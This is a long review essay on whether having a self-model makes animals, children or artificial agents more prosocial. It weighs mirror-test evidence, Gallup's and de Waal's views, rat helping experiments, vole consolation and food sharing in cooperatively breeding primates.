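# Does a self-model make an agent more prosocial? Evidence from animals, children and AI

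## What a self-model is and what counts as prosocial behaviour

Some animals treat their image in a mirror as an image of themselves, and some comfort companions in distress. Since the 1980s, psychologists and biologists have argued over whether the first ability makes the second possible. The argument began in comparative psychology, the study of how minds differ between species, and now includes research on young children and artificial agents. The general question is whether having a model of itself makes an agent more likely to act in ways that benefit others.

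Two chimpanzee behaviours motivate the question. In the first, a chimpanzee wakes from an anaesthetic with red dye on its brow. It can't feel or smell the dye, and rarely touches it until it looks in a mirror. Then it uses its reflection to guide its fingers to the mark. In the second, two chimpanzees have fought, and a third that took no part goes to the loser and embraces it. Primatologists call this consolation, meaning friendly contact that a bystander offers to a distressed individual.

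A self-model may make an animal more prosocial by letting it use its knowledge of itself to understand what another is going through. Testing this idea requires carefully defined terms, because "self-awareness", "empathy" and "helping" each cover several things that can occur separately.

### Self-models and their grades

A self-model is information that an agent holds about its own body, states or behaviour and uses to predict or guide itself. Khvatov (2026), in *The modal-modular model of animal self-representation*, restricts the related term "self-representation" to cases where the animal's own body or action is a variable in controlling its behaviour. An animal faced with several openings of different sizes needs no self-model to head for the largest, or to back out whenever it gets stuck. But if it inspects several openings, tries to enter only the one its body fits, and still chooses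 correctly when the shapes and positions change, it is probably using its own size to choose. A self-model in this sense requires no language or reflection, and the definition is not limited to animals.

Self-models differ in what they represent. The most basic kind represents the body as a thing that moves through space, and psychologists call it the "ecological self". *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates* (Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary, 2025) argues that any actively moving animal has to link its own movements to the sensations they produce. By that reasoning, even worms and molluscs have an ecological self.

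The higher grades come from the psychologist Alain Morin. His *Self-Awareness Part 1* (2011) defines self-awareness as the capacity to become the object of one's own attention. An animal that sees a blue object is conscious of the object, and it is self-aware if it also notices that it is seeing the object. Public self-awareness is attention to attributes that others can also observe, such as one's body, appearance and behaviour. Private self-awareness is attention to what others cannot observe, such as one's emotions, sensations, goals and memories. Morin places meta-self-awareness, the awareness that one is self-aware, above both.

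Kohda and colleagues treat the ecological self as part of public self-awareness. It seems better to keep the two separate, since an animal can steer its body through a gap without attending to its own appearance.

Researchers also disagree about the border between public and private self-awareness, and this disagreement bears directly on concern for others. Kohda and colleagues hold that a fish which recognises a photograph of itself must have a mental image of its own face, and they count that image as private self-awareness. Morin (2023), in *Self-awareness in fish?*, replied that such an image would be only a tiny aspect of private self-awareness and would not show whether the fish has access to its emotions, goals or memories. If self-knowledge helps an animal to understand another's fear, the useful kind is presumably knowledge of its own fear, which a mental image of its face does not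 provide.

Some researchers reject the idea of a ladder of selfhood. *A multidimensional approach to the self in non-human animals* (2025) treats the self as a pattern of many dimensions, including bodily, affective, social and narrative ones. Each comes in degrees, none is necessary or sufficient for having a self, and they form no hierarchy. An octopus might score low on the social dimension and high on the use of external objects. If this is right, there is no single answer to whether a self-model makes an agent more prosocial, and each dimension needs its own test.

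### The mark test

Most of the animal evidence comes from the mark test, which the psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970. *The Mirror Test* (Gallup, Anderson and Shillito) describes the original version. Gallup placed a full-length mirror outside the cages of individually housed chimpanzees for ten days. At first the chimpanzees made social displays at the reflection, as if it were another chimpanzee. After a few days the displays faded, and they began to use the mirror to groom parts of their bodies that they could not otherwise see. Gallup then anaesthetised them and dyed the brow above one eye and the top half of the opposite ear. He first recorded how often they touched those places without the mirror, and then brought it back.

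Later researchers divide the response to the mirror into stages. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, list social responses and inspection of the mirror, then contingency testing (odd or repetitive movements with which the animal seems to check whether the image moves in step), then self-directed behaviour. Researchers usually apply the mark only to animals that have reached the self-directed stage, as a confirmation.

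To pass the mirror test, an animal must investigate a mark on its own body that it can see only in the mirror, and must do so because it sees the mark. Researchers use several controls to rule out other causes. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes objected in 1994 that chimpanzees might touch their faces more in the mirror phase because the anaesthetic was wearing off. Gallup and colleagues, defending Gallup's own test, answer that most researchers wait for full recovery, sometimes for more than 24 hours. They also cite a 1997 experiment by Daniel Povinelli and others in which chimpanzees almost exclusively touched the marked brow and ear rather than the unmarked ones on the other side, a difference that drowsiness would not produce.

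Another worry is that an animal may see the mark, know where it is, and not care. Ahmad, Reiderman and colleagues (2025), in *Wild recognition*, dealt with this in a study of wild baboons, using the spot of a laser pointer as the mark. They compared three conditions:

| Where the spot fell | Mirror in view? | What the condition established |
|---|---|---|
| Hand or foot | No | Whether the baboon took any interest in such a spot |
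| Cheek or ear | No | Whether it could feel the laser, and how often it touched its face anyway |
| Cheek or ear | Yes | Whether it used the reflection to find the spot on itself |

Only clean, direct touches of the spot counted, not scratching or nose-wiping. If a baboon reaches for the spot on its hand but ignores the one on its face in the mirror, lack of interest in the spots doesn't explain its failure.

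The criterion for passing the mark test depends on the animal's body. A whale cannot touch its own head, so Mildener and colleagues asked whether a marked beluga turned the marked part of its body towards the mirror. They also gave the whales invisible sham marks, to tell a reaction to the mark from a reaction to the trainer's touch. Experimenters mark toddlers by putting rouge on their noses.

Researchers agree less about what a pass shows than about how to score one. Gallup and colleagues argue that an animal could not identify its reflection unless it already had a sense of self. The psychologist Robert Mitchell, whose argument Ahmad and colleagues describe, thinks two simpler abilities are enough: understanding how things in a mirror correspond to things outside it, and matching the felt movements of one's body to movements one sees. Neither involves knowing one's own emotions. If Mitchell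 is right, a pass is good evidence that an animal has a model of its own body, but doesn't settle whether it has other forms of private self-awareness.

Failing the test shows even less than passing it, because the test favours species that rely on sight and can reach the mark. The result also depends on whether the animal is curious enough to investigate the mark, as Khvatov points out.

### Sharing a feeling, caring about it and understanding it

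Many authors call any sensitive response to another's feelings "empathy", but definitions of the word vary widely, so narrower terms are safer. The most important difference between these terms is whether the agent makes a self–other distinction, that is, keeps track of which states are its own and which are another's.

| Term | What happens | Self–other distinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional contagion | The agent takes on another's emotional state | Not required |
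| Personal distress | Another's suffering upsets the agent, which seeks relief for itself | Not required |
| Sympathetic concern | The agent feels for the other, and the feeling is about the other's condition | Required |
| Perspective-taking | The agent works out what the other sees, knows, wants or feels | Required |

Contagion can turn into personal distress. *The multiple facets of empathy* attributes this to the missing self–other distinction, because an agent that cannot assign the bad feeling to the other can only deal with it as its own. This makes the chimpanzee's embrace harder to interpret. A bystander upset by the loser's screams might seek contact to calm itself, and from a distance this would look the same as an embrace meant to comfort the loser.

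Sympathetic concern does not require a matching emotion. In *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) imagine Anne, who feels sorry for Peter because he is angry about an injustice. She is not angry herself and thinks he has misread the situation. Perspective-taking requires no emotion. In another of their examples, an anaesthetist sees that a patient fears the needle and calms the patient without feeling afraid.

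Researchers disagree about how these states relate. The primatologist Frans de Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston proposed a "Russian doll" model, in which emotional contagion forms the core, sympathetic concern and consolation develop around it, and perspective-taking forms the outer layer. Newen and colleagues object that this order is too strict. People with psychopathy can be very good at working out what others think and feel, which is hard to explain if perspective-taking depends on shared feeling.

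### Behaviour and motive

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another, whatever its motive. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* (Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues, 2024) adds that the act must be voluntary and intentional, which excludes accidental benefits. If a chimpanzee in a tree drops a fruit and another picks it up, that alone is not sharing. Under this definition, the actor may want the other to be better off, want to feel competent, or expect a favour in return.

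Li, Déniz and colleagues (2025) argue in *Prosociality is centred on intentions, not outcomes* that an act need not succeed to count as prosocial. A toddler who offers a toy to a crying adult has tried to comfort them, even if the adult keeps crying. This definition is more useful for research on concern, because researchers can learn as much about the toddler's aims from a failed attempt as from a successful one. But when an attempt fails, they must infer the intention without a result to go by, which is harder with a chimpanzee than with a child.

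Neither definition specifies the actor's motive. Experimenters can investigate it by changing what the actor stands to gain. According to research on children that Li and colleagues summarise, material rewards and a chance to improve one's reputation do not increase early helping, which suggests that young children help out of real concern; older children also learn to help for strategic reasons. The same approach has given less clear results in animals. Rats will free a trapped cage-mate, sometimes before turning to chocolate within easy reach. Newen and colleagues cite experiments in which rats stopped helping when it brought them no social contact, which suggests that they wanted company, and another in which rats helped even without contact.

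An embrace that wins the bystander an ally is still prosocial behaviour, even if the motive is selfish. Strategic self-interest, by contrast, means using knowledge of oneself and others to gain at their expense, or to protect oneself against their wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Animal Social Cognition* (2024) describes a much-discussed experiment from 2000, in which Brian Hare and colleagues let a subordinate and a dominant chimpanzee compete for food, some of it hidden from the dominant by barriers. The subordinates tended to take the hidden food. Sceptics argue that they may have tracked the dominant's line of gaze without any concept of seeing. But if the subordinates did take the dominant's perspective, this was strategic self-interest, because they used it to get food for themselves.

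### Three possible relations, and what would count as evidence

A self-model might be a precondition of sympathetic concern. Gallup and colleagues give the example of holding a door for someone carrying a large box. You know what the person needs because you have been in that position. An animal that cannot attend to its own states has nothing to extrapolate from, so it should show no sympathy. They conclude the same about intentional deception and grudges, so on this view self-awareness makes bad conduct possible as well as good.

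Alternatively, a self-model might be irrelevant. Concern would then develop from an emotional response to another's state and a self–other distinction much simpler than what the mark test measures. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* reports signs of concern in infants at three months, more than a year before most children pass the test.

A self-model might instead improve an agent's predictions about others without changing its aims. Understanding a need does not lead an agent to help unless the agent also cares or has something to gain. *The emergence of human prosociality* (Jensen, Vaish and Schmidt, 2014) illustrates this with a passer-by who recognises that a homeless person needs money but gives none.

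The precondition view and the tool view are compatible, because a self-model could be required for sympathy and also be useful for deceit. The irrelevance view contradicts the precondition view. Much of the confusion in the debate comes from failing to distinguish three claims that differ in strength.

A self-model is *necessary* for concern if no agent without one shows concern. A single agent that showed concern without a self-model would refute this, but such an agent is hard to identify. Even in species that pass the mark test, such as elephants and magpies, Kohda and colleagues say that only about 30 to 40% of individuals pass, and they think the others probably recognise themselves too. If they are right, and if passing is unrelated to consoling, 60 to 70% of the consolers in such a species would fail the test despite having a self-model. A consoler that fails the mark test is therefore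 weak evidence against necessity.

A self-model is *sufficient* for concern if every agent that has one shows concern. Some adults recognise themselves but are indifferent to the suffering of others, so a self-model is not sufficient. Necessity does not imply sufficiency, and Kohda and colleagues reason about self-awareness in the same way. They suggest that private self-awareness may be a prerequisite for attributing mental states to others. If so, finding that an animal attributes mental states to others would justify inferring that it has private self-awareness, but not the reverse.

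The claim that a self-model *makes concern more likely* can be true even if some agents with a self-model show no concern and some without one do. It is a claim about rates, so testing it requires comparing agents that have a self-model with otherwise similar agents that lack one. Such comparisons are difficult to make. Children who recognise themselves are usually older than children who do not, and species that pass the mark test also differ from those that fail in brain size and social life. The most direct evidence would come from giving a self-model to some agents and not to others, with everything else held constant. Nobody can do that with elephants, but a programmer can do something close to it with artificial agents.

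## The view that self-awareness makes sympathetic concern possible

Gordon Gallup, who devised the mark test, also gave the best-known argument that an animal must be aware of itself before it can sympathise with others. In 1982 he argued that an animal uses knowledge of its own mind to attribute mental states such as beliefs, wants and feelings to others. He thought this ability, called theory of mind, made sympathy possible, among other things. Frans de Waal later reached a similar conclusion, but he thought that an animal picks up another's feeling automatically and needs a sense of self to recognise that the feeling started with the other animal.

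### Gallup's inference from one's own mind to other minds

According to Calmette and Meunier (2024), Gallup's hypothesis is that individuals can infer the mental states of others because they can monitor their own in similar circumstances. *Is self‐awareness necessary to have a theory of mind?* traces the hypothesis to the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey and reviews the evidence that comparative and developmental psychologists have gathered on it since.

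Gallup argues that an animal that recognises its reflection can become the object of its own attention, which is what he means by self-awareness. Such an animal knows what it was like to be hungry, frightened or trapped, and what caused those states. When it sees another animal in the same kind of situation, it can infer that the other is in the same kind of state. "Knowledge of self is an inductive springboard for an inferential knowledge of others," Gallup and colleagues write. In their example of the person with the large box, the helper infers that the person intends to leave the building and that full hands will make it hard to open the door. An animal without self-awareness might still be upset by another's cries, but Gallup and colleagues expect it to show neither sympathy nor gratitude.

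Proponents of this view cite people who have trouble recognising themselves. People with schizophrenia often respond to their reflection as if it were someone else, and tend to have difficulty inferring what others think. Autistic children learn to recognise themselves later than other children, and as many as 30% may never do so. As a group, they also have more difficulty inferring what others think. Brain injuries seem to fit the same pattern. One patient with damage confined to the right prefrontal cortex could identify other people in a mirror but insisted that his own reflection was not him. In another study, patients with damage to the right frontal lobe were worse than patients with damage elsewhere at judging what another person could see and at detecting deception.

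Most of this evidence compares groups, so it does not show that the same individuals have both difficulties. If 30% of autistic children never recognise themselves, Gallup's argument implies that they should have more trouble understanding other people than the other 70%. The brain evidence has a similar weakness, because two abilities can rely on neighbouring tissue without depending on each other.

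*Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish* raises two objections to Gallup's claim that theory of mind requires self-awareness. The first is that children recognise themselves in mirrors long before they pass the Sally–Anne test, which checks whether they understand that someone else can hold a false belief. This is consistent with Gallup's claim, since a precondition can be in place long before the ability that depends on it. The second objection is more serious. Some brain damage stops adults from recognising themselves in a mirror but leaves their theory of mind intact. Gallup could answer that these patients are still self-aware in other ways, but he would then have to accept that someone can fail the mirror test and still be self-aware.

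Even if the inference works as Gallup describes, it explains how an animal could know that another is suffering, but not why it would want to help. Gallup himself lists intentional deception among the results of self-awareness. De Waal's account does include a source of motivation.

### De Waal's account of shared feeling

In 2002, Preston and de Waal proposed that all forms of empathy rest on a perception–action mechanism. According to *Putting the Altruism Back into Altruism* (de Waal, 2008), when one animal attends to another's emotional state, its brain automatically activates its own representations of similar states. These produce matching responses in its body, so it shares some of what the other feels. The more similar the two animals are, and the closer their relationship, the stronger the effect.

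De Waal cites evidence that, in humans, perceiving an emotion involves some of the same mechanisms as feeling it. Part of the insula, a brain region, is active both when people feel disgust and when they see it in someone else. People's facial muscles also respond to pictures of facial expressions shown too briefly to be consciously perceived. These responses are too fast to depend on the kind of deliberate inference Gallup describes. The mechanism uses the observer's own emotional states, but the observer doesn't need to know that they are its own.

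But without that knowledge, shared feeling can turn into personal distress. When an older monkey punishes an infant rhesus macaque and the infant keeps screaming, other infants embrace it, mount it or pile on top of it. De Waal thinks that these infants have caught the distress and are trying to calm themselves rather than comfort the screaming infant.

In *The monkey in the mirror*, de Waal, Dindo and colleagues (2005) point out that recognising a reflection has no obvious use in the wild, so natural selection is unlikely to have favoured it directly. They think it matters as a sign that an animal distinguishes more sharply between itself and others. Such an animal, in their view, can connect with another's distress "without losing sight of who actually is in the situation" that caused it. It keeps the two sets of emotions apart, and can attend to the other's trouble and not just to its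 own discomfort.

In the Russian doll model, emotional contagion is the core, and the distinction between self and other increases with each layer outwards. The outermost layer includes perspective-taking and targeted helping, which is help fitted to the other's particular need. Tree-bridging in orangutans shows how the layers can combine in a single act. A youngster whimpers because it can't cross from one tree to the next. Ape mothers often whimper briefly in response, which suggests contagion. The mother then goes back, sways her own tree towards the youngster and drapes her body across the gap. To do that, she has to understand why the youngster is upset and where it is trying to go.

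It is less clear which layer needs the kind of self-model that a mirror test detects. According to de Waal, concern requires an animal to separate emotions that arise in itself from emotions it has picked up from others, and many mammals can do this. In one study, family members pretended to be sad, in pain or choking, and pet dogs and cats responded much as one-year-old children did, for example by putting their heads in the person's lap. De Waal did not think dogs or cats recognise themselves in mirrors. He links self-recognition to a further step, attributing the emotion to the other.

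Yet de Waal also treats consolation as a form of sympathetic concern, and cites its absence in monkeys as evidence that empathy and self-recognition go together. If a dog can show concern without recognising itself, it isn't obvious why a monkey would need self-recognition to console. The hypothesis would be easier to test if its proponents said in advance which behaviours depend on self-recognition, but de Waal's phrase "advanced expressions of empathy" is open to interpretation.

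### Which species, ages and individuals should show concern

De Waal calls the prediction that self-recognition and advanced empathy appear together, both in evolution and in childhood, the co-emergence hypothesis. He credits Gallup with proposing the evolutionary part. The two researchers' versions differ in what they imply for animals and children that do not recognise themselves:

| Comparison | Gallup's version | De Waal's version |
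|---|---|---|
| Between species | Species that don't recognise themselves show no sympathy | Consolation and targeted helping are typical of species that recognise themselves; other species may show simpler forms of empathy |
| Between ages | Children take account of others' feelings only after they recognise themselves | Higher forms of empathy appear at about the same time as self-recognition, and contagion appears earlier |
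| Between individuals | People who lack self-recognition have trouble inferring what others think and feel | Among children of the same age, those who recognise themselves show more of the higher forms of empathy |

The contrast between apes and monkeys was the original evidence for the species prediction. When de Waal reviewed the field in 2008, researchers had found consolation in several ape species and had looked for it in monkeys without success. Macaque mothers did not comfort even their own offspring after a fight.

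Dolphins and elephants provided a harder test of the hypothesis. Observers had long described both as supporting sick or injured companions, and in 1983 Gallup predicted that both would recognise themselves in mirrors. Dolphins passed a mark test in 2001. Elephants had failed in an earlier study, but in 2005 de Waal and colleagues wrote that more research was needed before calling them an exception. The following year, a team that included de Waal reported that an elephant had passed. Gallup had predicted this more than twenty years earlier, which gives the hypothesis some support. But the evidence that these animals help each other came mostly from anecdotes, which de Waal accepts can be interpreted in several ways. Dolphins and elephants also have large brains and complex social lives, so someone who thought that either of these produced both helping and self-recognition could have made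 the same prediction.

Gorillas are a harder case because the two camps disagree about whether they recognise themselves. Gallup and colleagues say that most studies have found no convincing evidence that they do, and suggest that a less developed frontal cortex may be why. De Waal and colleagues include gorillas among the apes that can pass the mirror test. Consolation by gorillas would count against Gallup's version of the view if he is right about the mirror studies, but would fit de Waal's version if de Waal is right.

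Gallup and de Waal also differ over animals that clearly fail the mirror test. Gallup treats self-awareness as something a species either has or lacks, whereas de Waal and colleagues expect intermediate grades. They looked for one in brown capuchin monkeys. Eight females and six males each faced a familiar monkey of their own sex twice, a stranger of their own sex twice and a mirror twice. None of them used the mirror to inspect parts of their bodies they couldn't normally see, so the researchers did not think the monkeys recognised themselves.

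But the capuchins did treat the reflection differently from a stranger. Females made about 38 times more eye contact with the mirror than with a stranger, and males about 11 times more. Observers who watched recordings without being told the condition identified it correctly 77% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Most of the differences appeared in the first five minutes, so the monkeys probably did not learn them during the experiment.

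Capuchins may also be intermediate in their response to distress. They do not approach victims to console them, but they do reassure distressed monkeys that come to them for contact. A gradual version of the co-emergence hypothesis would predict this match between mirror response and response to distress, though one species can't establish a trend. It is also uncertain what the capuchins saw in the mirror. Males often squealed and curled up in front of it, and some later became reluctant to enter the test chamber if anything nearby looked like a mirror. This is hard to explain if they understood that no other monkey was there.

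Another difficulty is that researchers have reported perspective-taking in several mammals and birds that do not recognise themselves. De Waal concedes that the link between the two abilities may therefore be "relatively loose". He adds that these reports concern finding or hiding food rather than responding to distress, so they do not count against his claim about empathy. They are a bigger problem for Gallup, whose argument covers all attribution of mental states, including working out what a rival knows about hidden food.

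In children, the prediction concerns the period between 18 and 24 months, when toddlers in Western cultures generally begin to recognise themselves. Several studies link this change to comforting and helping, and de Waal cites one in which the link remained after the researcher controlled for age. But much else changes in the same months. *Comparing the Performances of Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) and Gorillas (Gorilla gorilla gorilla)* lists pretend play, the use of personal pronouns and self-conscious emotions alongside empathic concern. Similar timing therefore can't show that self-recognition makes concern possible. Both might depend on a more general ability, such as holding two representations of the same thing in mind.

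### Do the layers depend on one another?

Newen and colleagues cite both psychopathy and narcissistic personality disorder against the Russian doll model. They argue that people with either condition can take another's perspective and act on it skilfully without sympathetic concern, which should be impossible if each layer depends on the one inside it. Some people with psychopathy use this skill to harm others. Rats that open a trapped companion's cage pose the opposite problem, because they seem to give targeted help with almost no sign of perspective-taking.

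Preston and others defended the layered model in a 2020 review, which Newen and colleagues summarise. The review presents evidence that people with narcissistic personality disorder can still share others' feelings, but do so less strongly or are less motivated to. Newen and colleagues reply that having a capacity is different from using it. Someone who can share another's fear may still, on most occasions, work out that the other is afraid without feeling anything.

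This reply succeeds if the Russian doll model describes what happens each time one individual understands another. It is weaker if the model describes how the abilities develop. A child might need to share other people's fear to learn what fear is like and how it shows in a face, and later be able to recognise a frightened face while feeling calm. Refuting that claim would require a person who understood others well despite never having shared their feelings. The reduced capacity to share feelings described in the 2020 review is not enough to refute it.

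Part of the disagreement is also about words. De Waal reserves "empathic perspective-taking" for cases that include emotional engagement. He accepts that perspective-taking can occur without it, and says that it "could just as easily lead to torture as to helping". He and his critics therefore agree that understanding another's mind does not by itself produce concern. In de Waal's account, a self-model allows an animal to recognise that the distress it feels belongs to another, but a clearer sense of self will not make the animal care if it feels no distress.

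Newen and colleagues would replace the layers with a profile of five dimensions. Three concern what an animal registers about another: its emotional state, its situation, and its thoughts and wants. The other two are how flexibly the animal behaves and how well it coordinates with others. They leave the self–other distinction off the list because almost all the abilities they measure already involve it to some degree. If they are right, an animal might distinguish its own goals from a partner's when it cooperates and still confuse its own distress with a companion's. A single pass or fail on the mirror test would then be a poor guide to whether the animal can make the distinction that comforting requires.

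## The view that care needs shared feeling, not a self-model

Gallup and de Waal both link the richer forms of care to self-recognition. Supporters of a rival view accept de Waal's idea that feelings spread from one animal to another, but think care does not require a self-model. They argue that an animal helps because another's distress upsets it or because it is attached to the other, and that it need not know whose distress it is feeling. They trace both causes to parental care and expect the most helping in species whose members raise their young together.

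Emotional contagion may be enough to make an animal give up food. *Understanding social attachment as a window into the neural basis* describes an old experiment in which rats pressed a lever for food but stopped when each press also shocked a neighbouring rat. Rhesus monkeys also refused to pull a chain that fed them if it shocked a companion. But in both cases the animal spared the other by doing nothing, and fear can also make an animal freeze, so help that requires action is better evidence of care.

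### Rats that free trapped companions

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, put a rat in an arena with its cagemate trapped in a tube. The free rat could open the tube by tipping its door over, but nobody taught it how. Each pair had one session a day for 12 days. If the free rat had not opened the door by a set time, the experimenter opened it halfway, because rats that failed early on tended to give up. Only openings before then counted.

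By the last few days, 23 of the 30 free rats were regularly opening the door within minutes. Only 5 of the 40 control rats became regular openers. Their tube was empty, held a toy rat, or was empty with a cagemate behind a screen. The behaviour looked deliberate. At first the rats froze when the door fell, but later they settled on one way of opening it and no longer seemed surprised.

In a further test, the tube opened into a separate arena, so the two rats could not meet afterwards. Nine rats that had already learned to open the door kept opening it for a cagemate over about four weeks, but stopped when the tube was empty. Other rats were given two tubes, one holding a cagemate and the other five chocolate chips. They opened both about equally fast, and the freed cagemate got 1.5 of the chips on average. Wan, Kirkman and colleagues (2021) could not reproduce the sharing in *Failure to Find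 Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats*, so that result is less secure than the door-opening.

Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues conclude that the rats acted to end distress, "either their own or that of the trapped rat". The experiment can't separate these two motives, personal distress and sympathetic concern. The researchers doubt that the rats were just silencing unpleasant alarm calls, because the calls occurred in only about 15% of recordings. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)* reports that rats given an anxiety-reducing drug freed trapped companions less often, and suggests that the drug may reduce sympathy. But a calmer rat would also have less distress of its own to relieve.

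### Do the rats want to help, or do they want company?

In 2014, sceptics proposed the simpler explanation that rats open the door because they like company. The nine rats in the separated test had first learned that opening the door let a companion join them, and might have kept opening it out of habit or because they still expected company. So the sceptics reversed the order. Rats that started with the separated test opened the door less and less, and sped up only once opening it brought contact. When contact stopped again, they continued to open the door for another 27 sessions. Persistence in the separated test therefore doesn't rule out a desire for company. Trapped rats also often went back into the tube in later sessions, so they may not have found it very unpleasant.

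In 2021, other researchers gave 19 male rats a choice between three chambers. One held a rat in a restraining tube, another held a loose rat, and the third was empty. Entering the first chamber led to the restrained rat's release, and both occupied chambers offered a minute of contact through a perforated divider. In the first 12 trials, the rats chose the loose rat 48% of the time, the restrained rat 30% and the empty chamber 23%. In the next 12, no rat chose the restrained rat more often than both alternatives.

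The rats did not prefer the restrained companion, which they should have done if they mainly wanted to relieve distress. But an experimenter opened the tube by pulley when a rat came in, so the rats may not have realised they were causing the release. The companions were also not their cagemates. The result is stronger evidence against a general urge to rescue than against a wish to help a familiar companion.

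Newen and colleagues cite a contrary result from a 2020 experiment by Stewart Cox and Carmela Reichel, in which rats helped without social contact. But when the researchers made each release take more and more work, the rats put in less effort if they could not interact with the other rat afterwards. In *The role of the anterior insula during targeted helping behavior* (2022), Cox, Kearns and colleagues suppressed activity in part of the insula. The rats then helped less but explored other rats as much as before. If they had been helping only for the company, both behaviours should have declined.

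Ruzal, Trachtenberg and colleagues, including Ben-Ami Bartal, addressed the contact explanation more directly in *Dissociating neural circuits of social and prosocial reward in rat helping behavior* (2026). A clear, perforated divider kept the rats apart after every release in all 12 sessions. Five of eight rats with a trapped cagemate became regular openers, as did four of eight with a trapped stranger of an unfamiliar strain, but none of the eight with an empty tube learned to open it. In a larger group of males and females, 31 of 56 became openers. When the researchers suppressed the nucleus accumbens, a brain region involved in reward, the rats still helped but were less friendly towards other rats.

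When release leads to contact, rats seldom free strangers of an unfamiliar strain, although *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* reports that they do after living with a rat of that strain. The prospect of meeting a strange animal may normally deter them, and the divider prevents such a meeting. A wish for company therefore probably explains only some of the door-opening. But even a rat that wants to end a companion's distress may not need to know anything about its own mind.

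### Voles that groom and mice that pull tongues

Until 2016, most reports of consolation came from observers watching apes, dogs, crows and other animals after fights. In *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016) found a way to study consolation in the laboratory, using prairie voles, small rodents that form lasting pairs and rear their young together.

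The researchers separated two voles that lived together. Out of its partner's sight, one vole either sat alone or received five mild foot shocks, each paired with a tone, over 24 minutes. When the two reunited, the partner groomed a shocked vole sooner and for longer than usual, but did not do this after a separation without shocks. The contact also seemed to calm the shocked voles. Those that spent five minutes alone afterwards were more anxious than unshocked voles, while those that spent the time with a partner were not.

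The partners also took on some of the shocked voles' stress. When a perforated barrier separated the two, levels of the stress hormone corticosterone in one accounted for 82% of the variation in the other. This is a natural form of coupling, in which another's condition directly changes an agent's own state. Programmers can build something similar into artificial agents. But contagion alone does not explain the grooming, because voles groomed stressed mates, siblings and cagemates more than usual, but not stressed strangers.

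Attachment seems to work here through oxytocin, a hormone involved in birth, nursing and maternal care that also acts in the brain. Burkett and colleagues injected a drug that blocks oxytocin receptors into the fluid-filled spaces of the brain. The voles still groomed as much as usual, but they no longer increased their grooming when a partner was stressed. Injecting the drug into the anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to empathy in humans, had the same effect, but injecting it into an adjacent region had no effect.

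The meadow vole, a close relative of the prairie vole, does not form lasting pairs, and its young get less care, from only one parent. Meadow voles did not groom stressed companions more than unstressed ones. Nobody has shown that the two species differ in self-knowledge. Comparing two species can't establish the cause, but the attachment explanation predicts this difference in consoling.

Mice respond even to companions that show no distress. In *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, experimenters put an anaesthetised mouse in a box with a bystander and filmed them for 15 minutes. The bystander gripped the other mouse's tongue with its teeth, pulled it out of the mouth and tugged it repeatedly. During the tugging, the unconscious mouse's legs and body shook. The researchers conclude that the tugging helps rouse the mouse through a connection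 between tongue and brain.

Pulling an unconscious companion's tongue looks like first aid, but Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, cautions against reading human intentions into a similar result. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* had already attributed mice's opening of a companion's tube to interest in the tube. Tongue-pulling is also hard for the shared-feeling view to explain, because an unconscious mouse expresses no fear or pain for the bystander to share. The bystander may be upset by its companion's stillness, but the companion would not be feeling the same distress. If the behaviour is help, it suggests that some help needs neither a self-model nor emotional contagion.

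### Shared child-rearing and giving food

Burkett and colleagues suggest that empathy grew out of the brain mechanisms for maternal care. The anthropologist Sarah Hrdy makes a related argument about cooperative breeding, in which other group members help parents raise their young. *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation* summarises her as arguing that these helpers must have some prosocial motivation, even if it evolved through helping relatives or they help partly to avoid punishment.

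Mothers provide almost all the care for young in other living apes, whereas human fathers, grandparents and others provide about half of it after early infancy, on average across many cultures. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* reports that callitrichids, the family of small monkeys that includes marmosets and tamarins, are the only other primates in which parents and helpers both feed the young extensively. A marmoset with food will often hold it out, call to the young and wait for them to take it. *Marmoset prosociality is intentional* reports that members of captive groups may share up to 80% of the food they obtain in sharing tests.

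Researchers call unrequested giving "proactive prosociality". In 2014, Judith Burkart and colleagues measured it across primate species with a group task in which an animal can work a device that brings food within its companions' reach but not its own. Burkart (2015), in *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance*, reports that across lemurs, monkeys and apes, giving is linked to care of infants by animals other than the mother, and that it is highest in humans and callitrichids such as marmosets. If giving followed brain size or general intelligence, chimpanzees would rank next to humans, with marmosets well behind.

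Differences within a species also fit this explanation. Among 49 marmosets, groups with more female helpers gave less. Males gave more if they were older or had experience rearing infants, but females did not. Burkart attributes these differences to the sexes' different reproductive strategies, which make female helpers more ambivalent about rearing another female's infants. A difference in self-awareness seems unlikely to produce the same pattern.

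Shared care does not perfectly predict prosociality. *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids* lists cottontop tamarins and meerkats, which both breed cooperatively, among the species that failed to show prosocial tendencies in experiments. Methods may explain some of these exceptions. When Burkart added data from five cottontop tamarins and five lion tamarins, the marmoset results became stronger.

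Chimpanzees are on the same list of failures. In a typical prosocial-choice test, a chimpanzee chooses between food for itself alone and the same food for itself plus some for a partner. It loses nothing by choosing the generous option, so if it does so no more often with a partner present than without one, it appears indifferent. But Newen and colleagues, who count help that requires a sacrifice as well as help that doesn't, rate prosociality in great apes as strong and the evidence for it as convincing. They also credit apes with recognising what others prefer, which researchers can test by seeing whether an animal hands over the object its partner wants.

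These judgements conflict less than they seem to. Newen and colleagues give chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans a single rating based on the highest score any of the three earned, so a strong rating for great apes does not mean that chimpanzees do well in every test. Chimpanzees might also help another chimpanzee that clearly needs something but ignore a partner that has no snack.

Chimpanzees recognise themselves in mirrors but do not reliably give food to others. Marmosets give food readily, although there is less evidence that they recognise themselves in mirrors. Self-recognition therefore does not guarantee giving and probably isn't necessary for it. The comparison is weaker evidence about concern, because a marmoset that offers food may not be responding to another's distress.

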